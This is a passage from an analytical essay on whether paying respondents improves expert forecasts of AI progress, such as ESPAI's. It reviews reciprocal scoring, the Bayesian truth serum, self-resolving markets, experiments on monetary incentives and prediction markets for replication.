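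Several rules avoid both problems by comparing respondents' answers with each other instead of with the outcome, so the organisers can pay at once. Forecasters call questions settled this way intersubjective. The simplest rule is to pay two people if their answers match, but this discourages them from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two people label the same picture, and one recognises an Iberian lynx. That person has a better chance of being paid for writing just "lynx", because the other probably won't know the species.

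### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person forecasts the event, and the organisers pay them according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Suppose the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the five members of the other group say 1%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 40%. The median is 6%. With a $50 quadratic bonus scored against that median, somebody who said 10% gets $49.92 and somebody who said 40% gets $44.22.

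If you expect the other group to be careful and to have the same evidence as you, your best guess at its median answer is your own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a natural meeting point, which people can coordinate on if they all expect each other to aim for accuracy.

But forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could also agree on a number that isn't their best estimate. Karger and his co-authors imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

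The paper adds assumptions to rule out the lazy equilibria. Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that someone in the group does. The prize is worth the effort, and anyone who does the work expects the others to do it too and reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by modelling the problem themselves.

This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. With payment for closeness to a median, which the paper recommends in practice, one diligent person has little influence. If 49 members of a 50-person group submit the result of a quick search, that result is the median, and the members of the other group do best by submitting it too. So most forecasters have to be diligent, or at least expect most others to be.

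Private knowledge is also a problem. Suppose a robotics researcher has unpublished results that raise their probability for some milestone to 30%, but expects the other group's median to be 12%. The researcher then expects to lose $1.62 of a $50 bonus by reporting 30% instead of 12%. Karger and his co-authors answer that large teams whose members share information will seldom miss anything useful. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That could work in a tournament with teams, but ESPAI respondents fill in the survey alone, without sharing information.

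### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The prediction earns more the closer it is to the actual distribution. The answer itself earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns money if it is more common than people predicted, and loses money if it is less common.

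Popular answers have no automatic advantage under this rule, since people will predict that they are popular. Honest answers earn more because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. Suppose the question is whether HLMI will exist by 2050, and researchers answer yes if they have seen a certain kind of evidence. They all know that either 60% or 20% of them have seen it, and they start out thinking the two figures are equally likely.

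A researcher who has seen the evidence now thinks there is a 75% chance that 60% of the field has seen it, and so expects half of the field to say yes. A researcher who hasn't seen it expects a third to say yes. The average prediction will be between a third and a half, so the first researcher expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and the second expects "no" to be more common than predicted. If everyone else answers honestly and each point is worth $10, the expected payments for the answer are as follows.

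| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen the evidence | gains $1.10 | loses $1.94 |
| Hasn't seen the evidence | loses $2.80 | gains 47 cents |

The example assumes the conditions that the method needs, which are that there are many respondents, that they start from the same beliefs and update them in the same way, and that they expect each other to be honest. Lehmann notes that people in public datasets often start from very different beliefs. This is surely true of AI researchers too, given how widely their HLMI forecasts differ.

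The truth serum also works only for questions with a fixed list of answers. To use it, ESPAI would have to replace the boxes where respondents enter years and probabilities with options such as "before 2035" and "2035 to 2050".

### A market settled by its last participant

Hanson's market maker pays people for improving a probability, but it has to wait for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last participant's forecast. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. If the last person's probability is r, the organisers pay each earlier participant

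b × [r ln(new / old) + (1 − r) ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))]

where "old" is the probability they found, "new" is the one they left and b sets the size of the stakes. In the earlier example, where b is $100 and a researcher raises the probability from 30% to 50%, Hanson's rule pays $51.08 if the event happens and costs $33.65 if it doesn't. If the market closes at 60%, the researcher gets 60% of that gain minus 40% of that loss, or $17.19. If it closes at 20%, the researcher loses $16.70.

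The last participant has seen the researcher's forecast, so the researcher might exaggerate it to influence them. This could be profitable, because the formula pays more when two people agree on something near certainty than when they agree on 60%. Srinivasan and his co-authors deal with this by paying the last few participants a flat fee. Everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is then separated from it by enough new evidence to outweigh their influence.

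The gap between a person's own belief and the final forecast they expect depends on how much each participant knows. If each participant has one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, the paper's formula implies that 21 later participants are enough to shrink the gap to one percentage point or less. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Evidence about AI in the 2040s is presumably closer to the 60% case.

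Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the paper's assumptions. The paper assumes that participants care only about their average payment, reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs, and know this about each other. It also assumes that different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so later participants can work out what earlier ones knew. Finally, everyone must have at least a little evidence, nobody's evidence can be decisive, and each person's evidence must be independent of the others', given the true answer. AI researchers break this last condition when they read the same papers and follow the same benchmark results. If a hundred researchers have read the same misleading paper, their reports together provide much less evidence than a hundred independent reports would.

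One attraction of the design is that it doesn't reward copying. If everyone repeats the opening probability, nobody has improved on it, and the scored participants get nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiment, and they call empirical tests the most important next step.

With all of these substitutes, answering honestly is the best policy only if enough other people do the same, whereas under an ordinary proper scoring rule it is the best policy whatever anyone else does.

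### Tests of accuracy

Karger and his co-authors ran the main experiment on reciprocal scoring in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten things that could be checked on June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Everyone got $5, and five people in each of three randomly assigned groups could win $100. The prizes went to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to those whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters in another, and to people drawn at random in the control group. In the table, lower error scores are better.

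| Basis for the $100 prizes | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring improved best guesses about as much as scoring against outcomes did, but it was slightly worse on the full range of forecasts, which included each person's 5% and 95% points (p = 0.03). The superforecasters scored −0.87 on best guesses, so reciprocal scoring closed about a third of the gap between them and the control group.

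As Lehmann points out, though, participants were predicting the superforecasters' answers rather than one another's. They had good reason to think the superforecasters would be close to the truth, and closer than they were themselves. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Nobody in either group would have that incentive for a question about 2100, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether two groups can keep each other accurate.

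A second study, in August 2020, did use two groups that predicted each other's estimates. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in all of 2021, but there had been nearly 317,000 by late September.

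After the tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%. This is small, but these were experienced forecasters who knew the purpose of the exercise.

Lehmann's review also describes a 2025 study of improbable events, in which Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. That is encouraging for questions about catastrophes, where small probabilities matter most. Another study in the review, on Australian box-office revenue, was less encouraging. People paid for closeness to the median guess did better than chance, but they were much more accurate on other questions that the researchers scored against real outcomes, although those questions may just have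 been easier.

Most experiments on the truth serum test whether people respond to a promise that honest answers will earn the most, because the researchers don't explain the formula. The promise does make answers more honest. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give money away donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%. When the hypothetical group was promised payment for honesty, the figure fell to 47%. But the same promise might have worked even if the truth serum hadn't been used to calculate the payments. The promise may also be false, since the payments favour honesty only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

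Overstating one's generosity also differs from not knowing when machines will do every job. In a study of American football, forecasters who received the promise and called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

There is also evidence that such rules can backfire. Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction, a method related to the truth serum, in a simple game that online workers played over many rounds. Players paid this way soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than players paid a flat fee. Cheating was unusually easy in this game and telling the truth took no effort, so the result may not apply to hard forecasts. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules of this general kind and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because a rule can't motivate respondents who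 don't understand it.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute adopted reciprocal scoring anyway, for lack of a better way to score distant events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which appeared three months before the institute's tournament began, argues for using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and the tournament did so.

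LEAP, the institute's panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, has also used an intersubjective question. In 2025 it described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. In the rapid one, AI can outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress.

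The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which the institute first reported as the probabilities of those scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that LEAP had asked for a share of votes, not a probability.

The critic was right. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and c the share who will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

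p × a + (1 − p) × c

and very different beliefs can lead to the same number.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so all three people do best by answering 23%. That answer equals the person's probability of the event if the panel is certain to judge correctly, as in the middle row, or if its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

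The critic also gave the example of a question about what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Under squared error, someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51%, which is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their chances. The critic thought that this person should answer 100%, because either almost all volcanologists will say yes or almost none will. The expected share is very close to the probability when nobody could dispute whether the event happened. The AI scenarios are much more open to dispute. According to one of the LEAP report's authors, some respondents thought that the slow scenario had already happened, while the critic considered it extremely ambitious for 2030.

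The wording also mixes a person's uncertainty about AI with the disagreement they expect among the panelists. Both are large, and Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to differences between people. Some panelists may also not have answered the question as written, and at least one later admitted to misreading it.

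The LEAP author at first defended calling the figures probabilities, citing research on reciprocal scoring, but agreed to add that each scenario was the "best matching" one and to make clearer in the report that the question relied on the panel's own verdict. By early December 2025 the institute had gone further and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

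A better version would ask for the chance that most panelists will choose "rapid", as LEAP later did when it asked about AGI. The organisers can still score the answer, but it is a probability about the panel's verdict and not directly about AI. LEAP would have to ask respondents separately what they believe about AI itself.

### Rewarding a shared mistake

The main objection to all of these rules is that they can pay people for predicting an error that everyone shares. For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025, and AI did win gold by then. Suppose one forecaster had privately believed the chance was 40%. The table compares the payments under a $50 quadratic bonus, taking 2.3% as the other group's median.

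| Answer | Scored against the outcome | Scored against the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $32.00 | $42.89 |
| 2.3% | $2.27 | $50.00 |

The reciprocal rule would have cost the forecaster about $7 for being right. On a question about 2100, nobody would learn within a working lifetime that the group had been wrong. AI researchers' forecasts are especially vulnerable to this problem because most of their recent errors about mathematics and coding were in the same direction.

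Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative is no financial incentive for accuracy. Organisers can't reward forecasters for being close to an answer nobody knows yet, so Karger and his co-authors argue that the only way left to encourage effort is to pay them for being close to other careful forecasters. Their control group, whose prizes didn't depend on accuracy, was less accurate and spent less time on the questions. When people in a field share most of their evidence, carefully predicting each other's answers may also produce better estimates than carelessly answering the question itself.

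This is a reasonable case for using the rules in a small tournament of skilled people who do a lot of research, but it is much weaker for ESPAI. A flat payment leaves respondents free to disagree with their colleagues, though it may not make them think. A record of what researchers believe is of little use if they are paid to hide unusual views. The COVID-19 forecasters mostly did not hide theirs, but thousands of strangers filling in a 16-minute survey might.

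An organiser could pay respondents a flat fee for their own probability and a bonus for predicting the median of everyone else's. Respondents would lose no money by disagreeing with the field, and predicting its answer might make them think harder about their own. But the bonus would directly reward only knowledge of the field's opinions, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effort of predicting those opinions carries over to respondents' own estimates.

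### Scoring the steps along the way

Another compromise is to pay for forecasts of nearer events that bear on the distant one. LEAP collects forecasts of this kind when it asks about programming tests. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro partly because progress on them could indicate that AI systems are becoming able to help improve AI. The result is known within a year or so, so the forecasts can be scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

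To connect such a question to HLMI, a survey could ask for three numbers. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some demanding test by the end of 2028. If it does, they give HLMI a 60% chance by 2047, and if it doesn't, 30%. Together these imply

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%

In 2029, the organisers can pay the researcher according to how accurate the 40% forecast was. They can also ask about HLMI again and check whether the answer has moved towards 60% or 30%, as the researcher said it would. A researcher who still answers 42% probably didn't mean the earlier numbers, or has learned something else in the meantime.

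But the bonus covers only the forecast of the test. The 60% and the 30%, which contain most of what a reader wants to know about HLMI, are still unpaid guesses. Organisers also can't simply rely on the people who do best on the near questions, because short-range accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests using intersubjective scores here too, by paying people to predict how informative other forecasters will find each short-range question. That would help organisers choose the test, but forecasters could still share a mistaken view of what passing it would mean.

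## Experiments on whether payment makes people answer better

A bonus, whether it depends on the outcome or on other people's forecasts, is useful only if it changes how people answer. It could make respondents spend more time and effort, or discourage expressive answering, which is using a survey answer to show a loyalty or a mood instead of stating a belief. It could also improve their judgment, meaning how well they draw conclusions from the evidence they have. In experiments, more effort often doesn't lead to better judgment, although the critics of ESPAI assume it would.

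### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people make well-known mistakes only because little is at stake. In the experiment, 1,236 university students in Nairobi each answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of a different type with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

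Students spent about as long on each question with $1.30 at stake as with nothing at stake. With $130 at stake, they spent 39% longer, or 72 seconds more per question on average, but their answers were hardly any better.

| Type of problem | Seconds per question, $1.30 | Seconds per question, $130 | Correct, $1.30 | Change with $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 157 | 213 | 38% | +9.9 points |
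| Updating a probability, stated in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Updating a probability, stated as numbers of people | 369 | 560 | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Testing a logical rule, abstract version | 175 | 227 | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Testing a logical rule, everyday version | 106 | 135 | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and people have to give the price of the ball. Many people say 10, but the answer is 5, and they could find the mistake with a quick check. Checking doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 4 points on the two most abstract problems, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the others.

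Another task more closely resembled ESPAI, where the years printed on the form seem to influence the answers. Students generated an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth. They said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated the quantity. Estimates were about 5 higher when the arbitrary number was 10 higher, with either bonus. If the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two formats has a similar cause, paying for accuracy might not close it.

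Enke and his co-authors also asked 45 researchers, and 23 Harvard students who had studied experimental economics, to predict these results, with $100 for the most accurate. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by 25% and the large one by another 25%. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval for actual performance, and 90% of those were too high. So even experts forecasting results in their own field, with a prize at stake, tended to overestimate how much money improves performance. No group made predictions without a prize, so we can't tell whether the prize helped.

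### Tasks that respond to effort

The Nairobi results are broadly in line with older research. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. Higher pay most often made no difference to average performance. They mostly used studies they already knew of and counted results instead of pooling the data, so they could have missed a small average benefit.

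One explanation for the mixed results is that thinking is like production, with effort as the labour and a person's knowledge and techniques as the capital. Payment can increase effort within an hour, but people take years to build up knowledge and techniques. Payment therefore helps most with tasks that people know how to do but don't try very hard at. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 checks that accountants look for in an audit. Those paid for each item they remembered recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise items on a new list, payment made little difference (16.3 compared with 15.8).

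Payment can also make predictions worse. Among experiments in which people made predictions from several pieces of information, the reviewers counted two where payment helped and four where it hurt. In one of those four, people predicted which students had won honours, using the students' grades and a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those who could earn 10 cents per prediction relied on the formula less and got 63% right, compared with 66% for the unpaid group. (The review's table gives slightly different percentages, but the direction is the same.) A bonus could also tempt AI forecasters to rely too much on their own ideas. This might make their forecasts worse, since individual participants in the 2022 tournament were less accurate than a rule that simply extended the current trend.

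Payment reduces the spread of answers more reliably than it improves the average, often because fewer people give extreme answers without thinking. This could help ESPAI, since a few careless answers can distort an average. But as Camerer and Hogarth point out, statistical methods such as trimmed means can also limit the influence of extreme answers, and they cost nothing. Much of the spread in ESPAI answers probably reflects real disagreement, which the organisers wouldn't want to remove.

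In the reviewed experiments, introducing a small bonus made a difference more often than increasing an existing one. In the 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues, the group with prizes for accuracy made clearly better forecasts, though the prizes came to a little over $1 per person. That is far less than the hundreds of dollars it would take to justify ten minutes' thought on purely financial grounds, so participants probably had other reasons to try.

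This trial is the best evidence here that paying for accuracy can improve forecasts. However, its questions were only about the month in which they were asked, and looking up recent figures helps a lot with such questions. The prize rules also made accuracy the goal, so the improvement may not have come from the money alone.

### Answers that state a loyalty

When Americans answer factual questions about the economy, supporters of the president's party tend to describe it as healthier than opponents do. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether the two sides really believe different things. They surveyed nationally representative samples while George W. Bush was president, and 618 people completed the survey in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions on facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. A randomly chosen group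 earned $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were wrong in the direction that suited their party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction. The difference, 11.5 percentage points, is the study's measure of partisan bias. Payment reduced this difference to 6.1 points and raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%.

In 2008, another group got no bonus but was told, in a message partly in red, that it was important to answer as accurately as they could. Both this group and the paid group were told they would see at the end how many answers they had got right.

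| Partisans' answers in 2008 | No incentive | $2 per correct answer | Appeal for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in their own party's favour | 38.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 35.7% | 33.5% |
| Wrong in the other direction | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Partisan bias | 9.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |

The appeal reduced people's bias towards their own party about as much as the money did, but it barely changed the share of correct answers about the economy. The paid group's gain in correct answers was significant across the two surveys, but in 2008 it was small enough to be due to chance. The reductions in bias have standard errors of more than 3 points, so the appeal may have been somewhat better or worse than the money at reducing bias.

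*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that paid people for correct answers and for saying "don't know". The small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The experiments also showed that people often recognise how little they know.

If a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 30 cents, anyone with less than a 30% chance of being right earns more on average by choosing "don't know". A similar option would let ESPAI respondents say they have no view on a milestone outside their field. Almost everyone who sees a question answers it, so a guess looks the same as a considered forecast. But if respondents were paid a flat amount, the option would also attract people who just wanted to finish quickly.

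If payment shrinks the partisan gap, that doesn't prove people had been hiding what they believed. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, political scientists widely accept that people make up many survey answers on the spot. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because a Republican is president. Payment for accuracy could make that person distrust the shortcut and guess differently, which is a small improvement in judgment, but the person still doesn't know the rate.

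Expressive answers are possible in ESPAI too. A researcher who is tired of hype might give a late date for HLMI to make a point, and one who is worried about AI might overstate the chance of extinction. None of these experiments measured how common this is among AI researchers, but the organisers could find out at almost no cost by showing an appeal for accuracy to a random half of the sample. The 2022 questionnaire did nearly the opposite by asking people to just give their current best guesses. An appeal might work less well on the most contentious questions. When the economic questions mentioned President Bush, the effect of the incentives fell by about half, though this could have been chance.

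### When respondents see the formula

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory can make answers less honest in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the instructions gave the chance that it had chosen red, for example eight in ten. The students then had to report that chance, so any other number was a mistake or a deliberate misreport.

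The experiment used the binarized scoring rule, which combines the quadratic formula with lottery tickets. The probability a student reported determined their chance of winning $8 for each colour the urn could be. The table shows these chances, and the overall chance of winning when the true probability of red is 80%.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
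|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Saying 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if the urn is red. That looks worthwhile to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely. It also appeals to someone who wants a reasonable chance of winning either way, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one point.

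Many students who saw these numbers gave reports that were too close to 50%, even though they were told that honest answers maximised their chance of winning. In the working-paper version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reported an error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Students paid under the same rule without seeing the numbers made far fewer errors, and their errors weren't biased towards 50%. Another group learned the numbers gradually from feedback after each round. Their error rate started low and rose to match that of the group shown the numbers from the start. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but errors were still common.

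*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, so it doesn't show whether other participants would behave the same way.

The distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusions. Earlier research had found that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete in a tournament. Danz and colleagues got the same result when they hid the numbers, but the gap in confidence disappeared when they showed the numbers.

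For a survey about AI, the danger is greatest with unlikely events. Suppose a respondent can win $50 under this rule and believes that an accident has a 1% chance of happening. Reporting 11% instead raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the accident happens, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. The exaggeration costs the respondent an average of 50 cents. If many respondents exaggerated in this way, the survey would report risks much higher than respondents believed them to be, and readers might think that payment had revealed hidden worries.

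Organisers who pay by formula should therefore tell respondents that honest answers give them the best chance of a bonus, and offer the details only to those who want them. Similarly, according to Lehmann, participants in the 2021 forecasting trial learned the general idea of the rules from examples, but not their exact workings. Withholding the details may be harder with AI researchers, many of whom already know the quadratic rule. They may also understand it better than undergraduates do, so a pilot should show the formula to a random half of respondents and compare the two groups' answers.

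These results don't justify going back to flat payments in every survey, because Danz and colleagues also cite experiments in which people reported their beliefs better with payment than without it, and better still when the payment rule rewarded honesty. But Camerer and Hogarth noted in 1999 that paying people in lottery tickets seemed to work less well in practice than in theory.

### Asking for care without a bonus

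In 1990, Robert Ashton published an experiment that compared payment with several other ways to improve people's predictions of company bond ratings. Participants saw three measures of each company's finances. Some could win a prize of about $121 in 1997 dollars, which went to the best two of 51 people. Camerer and Hogarth list the average number of correct ratings in each condition.

| Condition | Correct ratings |
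|---|---|
| No prize or help | 4.64 |
| Written justification | 5.31 |
| Feedback | 5.55 |
| Prize | 5.58 |
| Decision aid, no prize | 6.38 |
| Decision aid and prize | 6.04 |

Having to write down their reasons improved people's answers about 70% as much as the prize did. A decision aid, which gave people a score for each bond, helped almost twice as much as the prize. When people had the aid, adding the prize made their answers slightly worse, perhaps because they tried to do better than the aid.

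ESPAI could offer a similar aid by showing respondents the latest results on a relevant test, as the AI Digest survey did, and how quickly scores have risen. The organisers could also give feedback by showing how earlier forecasts for the same milestones turned out. Both additions would make the answers harder to compare with earlier rounds, so only a random part of the sample should see them. Asking respondents for written reasons is unlikely to be enough on its own, since LEAP's panelists give reasons and have still mostly underestimated AI progress.

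Asking the same person for a second estimate is cheaper. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of two guesses from one person was more accurate than either guess alone, and that waiting three weeks before the second guess increased the benefit. But ESPAI already averages answers from thousands of people, so a second estimate would do little to improve the headline date. It would be more useful for measuring how firmly each researcher holds a view, especially if the organisers asked for it in the other format.

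Training can help with errors that many people share. In the forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in the 2010s, participants who took a course of about an hour forecast world events more accurately than those who didn't. Among other things, the course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before. In the production model's terms, it gave them capital that payment can't immediately provide. But adding an hour of training to a 16-minute survey would probably reduce the number of researchers who take part.

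In 2021, Savage and colleagues proposed a more structured method for technology forecasts, in which technical experts would work over several rounds with people who understand policy and how new technologies spread. In a pilot, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is promising because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but wider ranges aren't necessarily better forecasts. The briefings would also be less useful for HLMI and FAOL, since respondents are supposed to judge what is feasible and ignore adoption.

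### From students and the public to AI researchers

None of these experiments paid AI researchers for their forecasts. Payment could have a smaller effect on researchers because most earn far more than students, so the same bonus would probably buy less of their time. It could also have a larger effect, because people who volunteer for experiments are often keen to do well anyway, which leaves less for money to add. Camerer and Hogarth warn against assuming that findings from such volunteers apply to survey respondents in general. ESPAI respondents are volunteers too, but the pilot showed that many of them wouldn't have replied without the $50.

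Incentives may work better on people with more skill. In one of the reviewed experiments, paying $2.42 per correct answer reduced the error rate only from 46% to 41% overall, but from 44% to 21% among people who did well on a test of perceptual ability. Prior and colleagues similarly found that incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference to those who knew little. Researchers answering questions about their own subfield are more like the knowledgeable group, so a bonus might persuade them to use what they know.

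Payment for accuracy is most likely to improve answers about near-term tasks, such as writing a school essay, because respondents can check what current models do. They can't look up a comparable fact about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an expert in computer vision doesn't necessarily know how long it will take to automate every job. Spending more time on that question might not bring researchers closer to the truth, just as students in Nairobi spent over seven minutes on a probability problem and still got it wrong.

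Short laboratory experiments may also understate the effect of incentives over several years. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people who expect to be paid for a skill can take classes, seek advice or practise, but few experiments last long enough to show this. They also think incentives are likely to work better when people learn how good their earlier decisions were. A bonus added to one ESPAI round, and paid years later, would give respondents little chance to learn. A panel that forecasts every few months and sees its scores would better test whether payment gradually improves judgment, provided that a randomly chosen group gets the same questions and feedback for a flat fee.

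## Prediction markets compared with asking the same people

Unlike a questionnaire, a prediction market pays for accuracy and lets traders see what others think, choose which questions to bet on and how much to stake, and change their minds until the market closes. Their bets produce a price, which isn't a simple average of their opinions. To find out how much all this adds, researchers have collected both bets and stated probabilities on the same questions, sometimes from the same people.

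### Scientists betting on their own field

In the closest parallel to ESPAI, scientists predict whether published findings in their own field will replicate, meaning that another team repeating the study will get the same result.

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) covered 44 studies from three leading psychology journals. The participants, who ranged from graduate students to professors, first stated the probability that each study would replicate. Each then got $100 to spend over two weeks on contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated. They couldn't bet on replications they were working on themselves.

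This is close to the commenter's proposal to give each survey respondent $100 to allocate. The main difference is that Hanson's automated market maker set the prices, so they moved as people traded. Spending the whole $100 on one study would raise its price from 50 to 82 cents. A trader who thought the study had a 65% chance would stop buying much earlier and look for better prices on other studies, whereas fixed prices would encourage them to put the whole $100 on one study.

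Other teams finished 41 of the replications. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 29 of them (71%). The average survey answer was right about 23 of the 40 studies with survey data (58%), which is not clearly better than chance. Giving more weight to people who said they knew the topic well reduced this to 20 out of 40. This is a mild reason not to rely on ESPAI respondents' own judgment of which of their answers deserve the most trust.

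Three more projects followed the same plan. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled all four and counted survey answers only from people who also traded, so the two methods drew on the same participants. The last row of the table comes from a newer project, reported in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). The error is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded 0 or 1.

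| Findings | Market correct | Survey correct | Market error | Survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 28 | 23 | 0.431 | 0.485 |
| 18 in experimental economics | 11 | 11 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| 24 in psychology, each repeated in many laboratories | 18 | 16 | 0.354 | 0.394 |
| 21 in social science, from *Nature* and *Science* | 18 | 18 | 0.303 | 0.348 |
| All 103 above | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 0.384 | 0.423 |
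| 28 classic findings in psychology and decision-making | 18 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The markets' lead of seven correct predictions out of 103 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and most of it comes from the first project. Their lower average error is statistically significant, but this measure, like the distance formula for payments, rewards exaggeration, and market prices were further from 50% than the average survey answers were. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration. The means, spreads and correlations that Gordon and his co-authors give imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, so the markets were still slightly ahead. In the newest project, the market was better on average distance (p = 0.011), but the Brier scores of 0.22 and 0.24 were not significantly different (p = 0.4).

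Combining the survey answers differently removes most of the difference in average error between the survey and the market. Gordon and his co-authors turned each person's probability into a vote for or against replication and used the share of votes in favour as the forecast. This reduced the survey's error from 0.422 to 0.39, close to the market's 0.384. Voting also makes forecasts more extreme, so some of the gain may come from the flaw in the measure.

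### What the bets didn't correct

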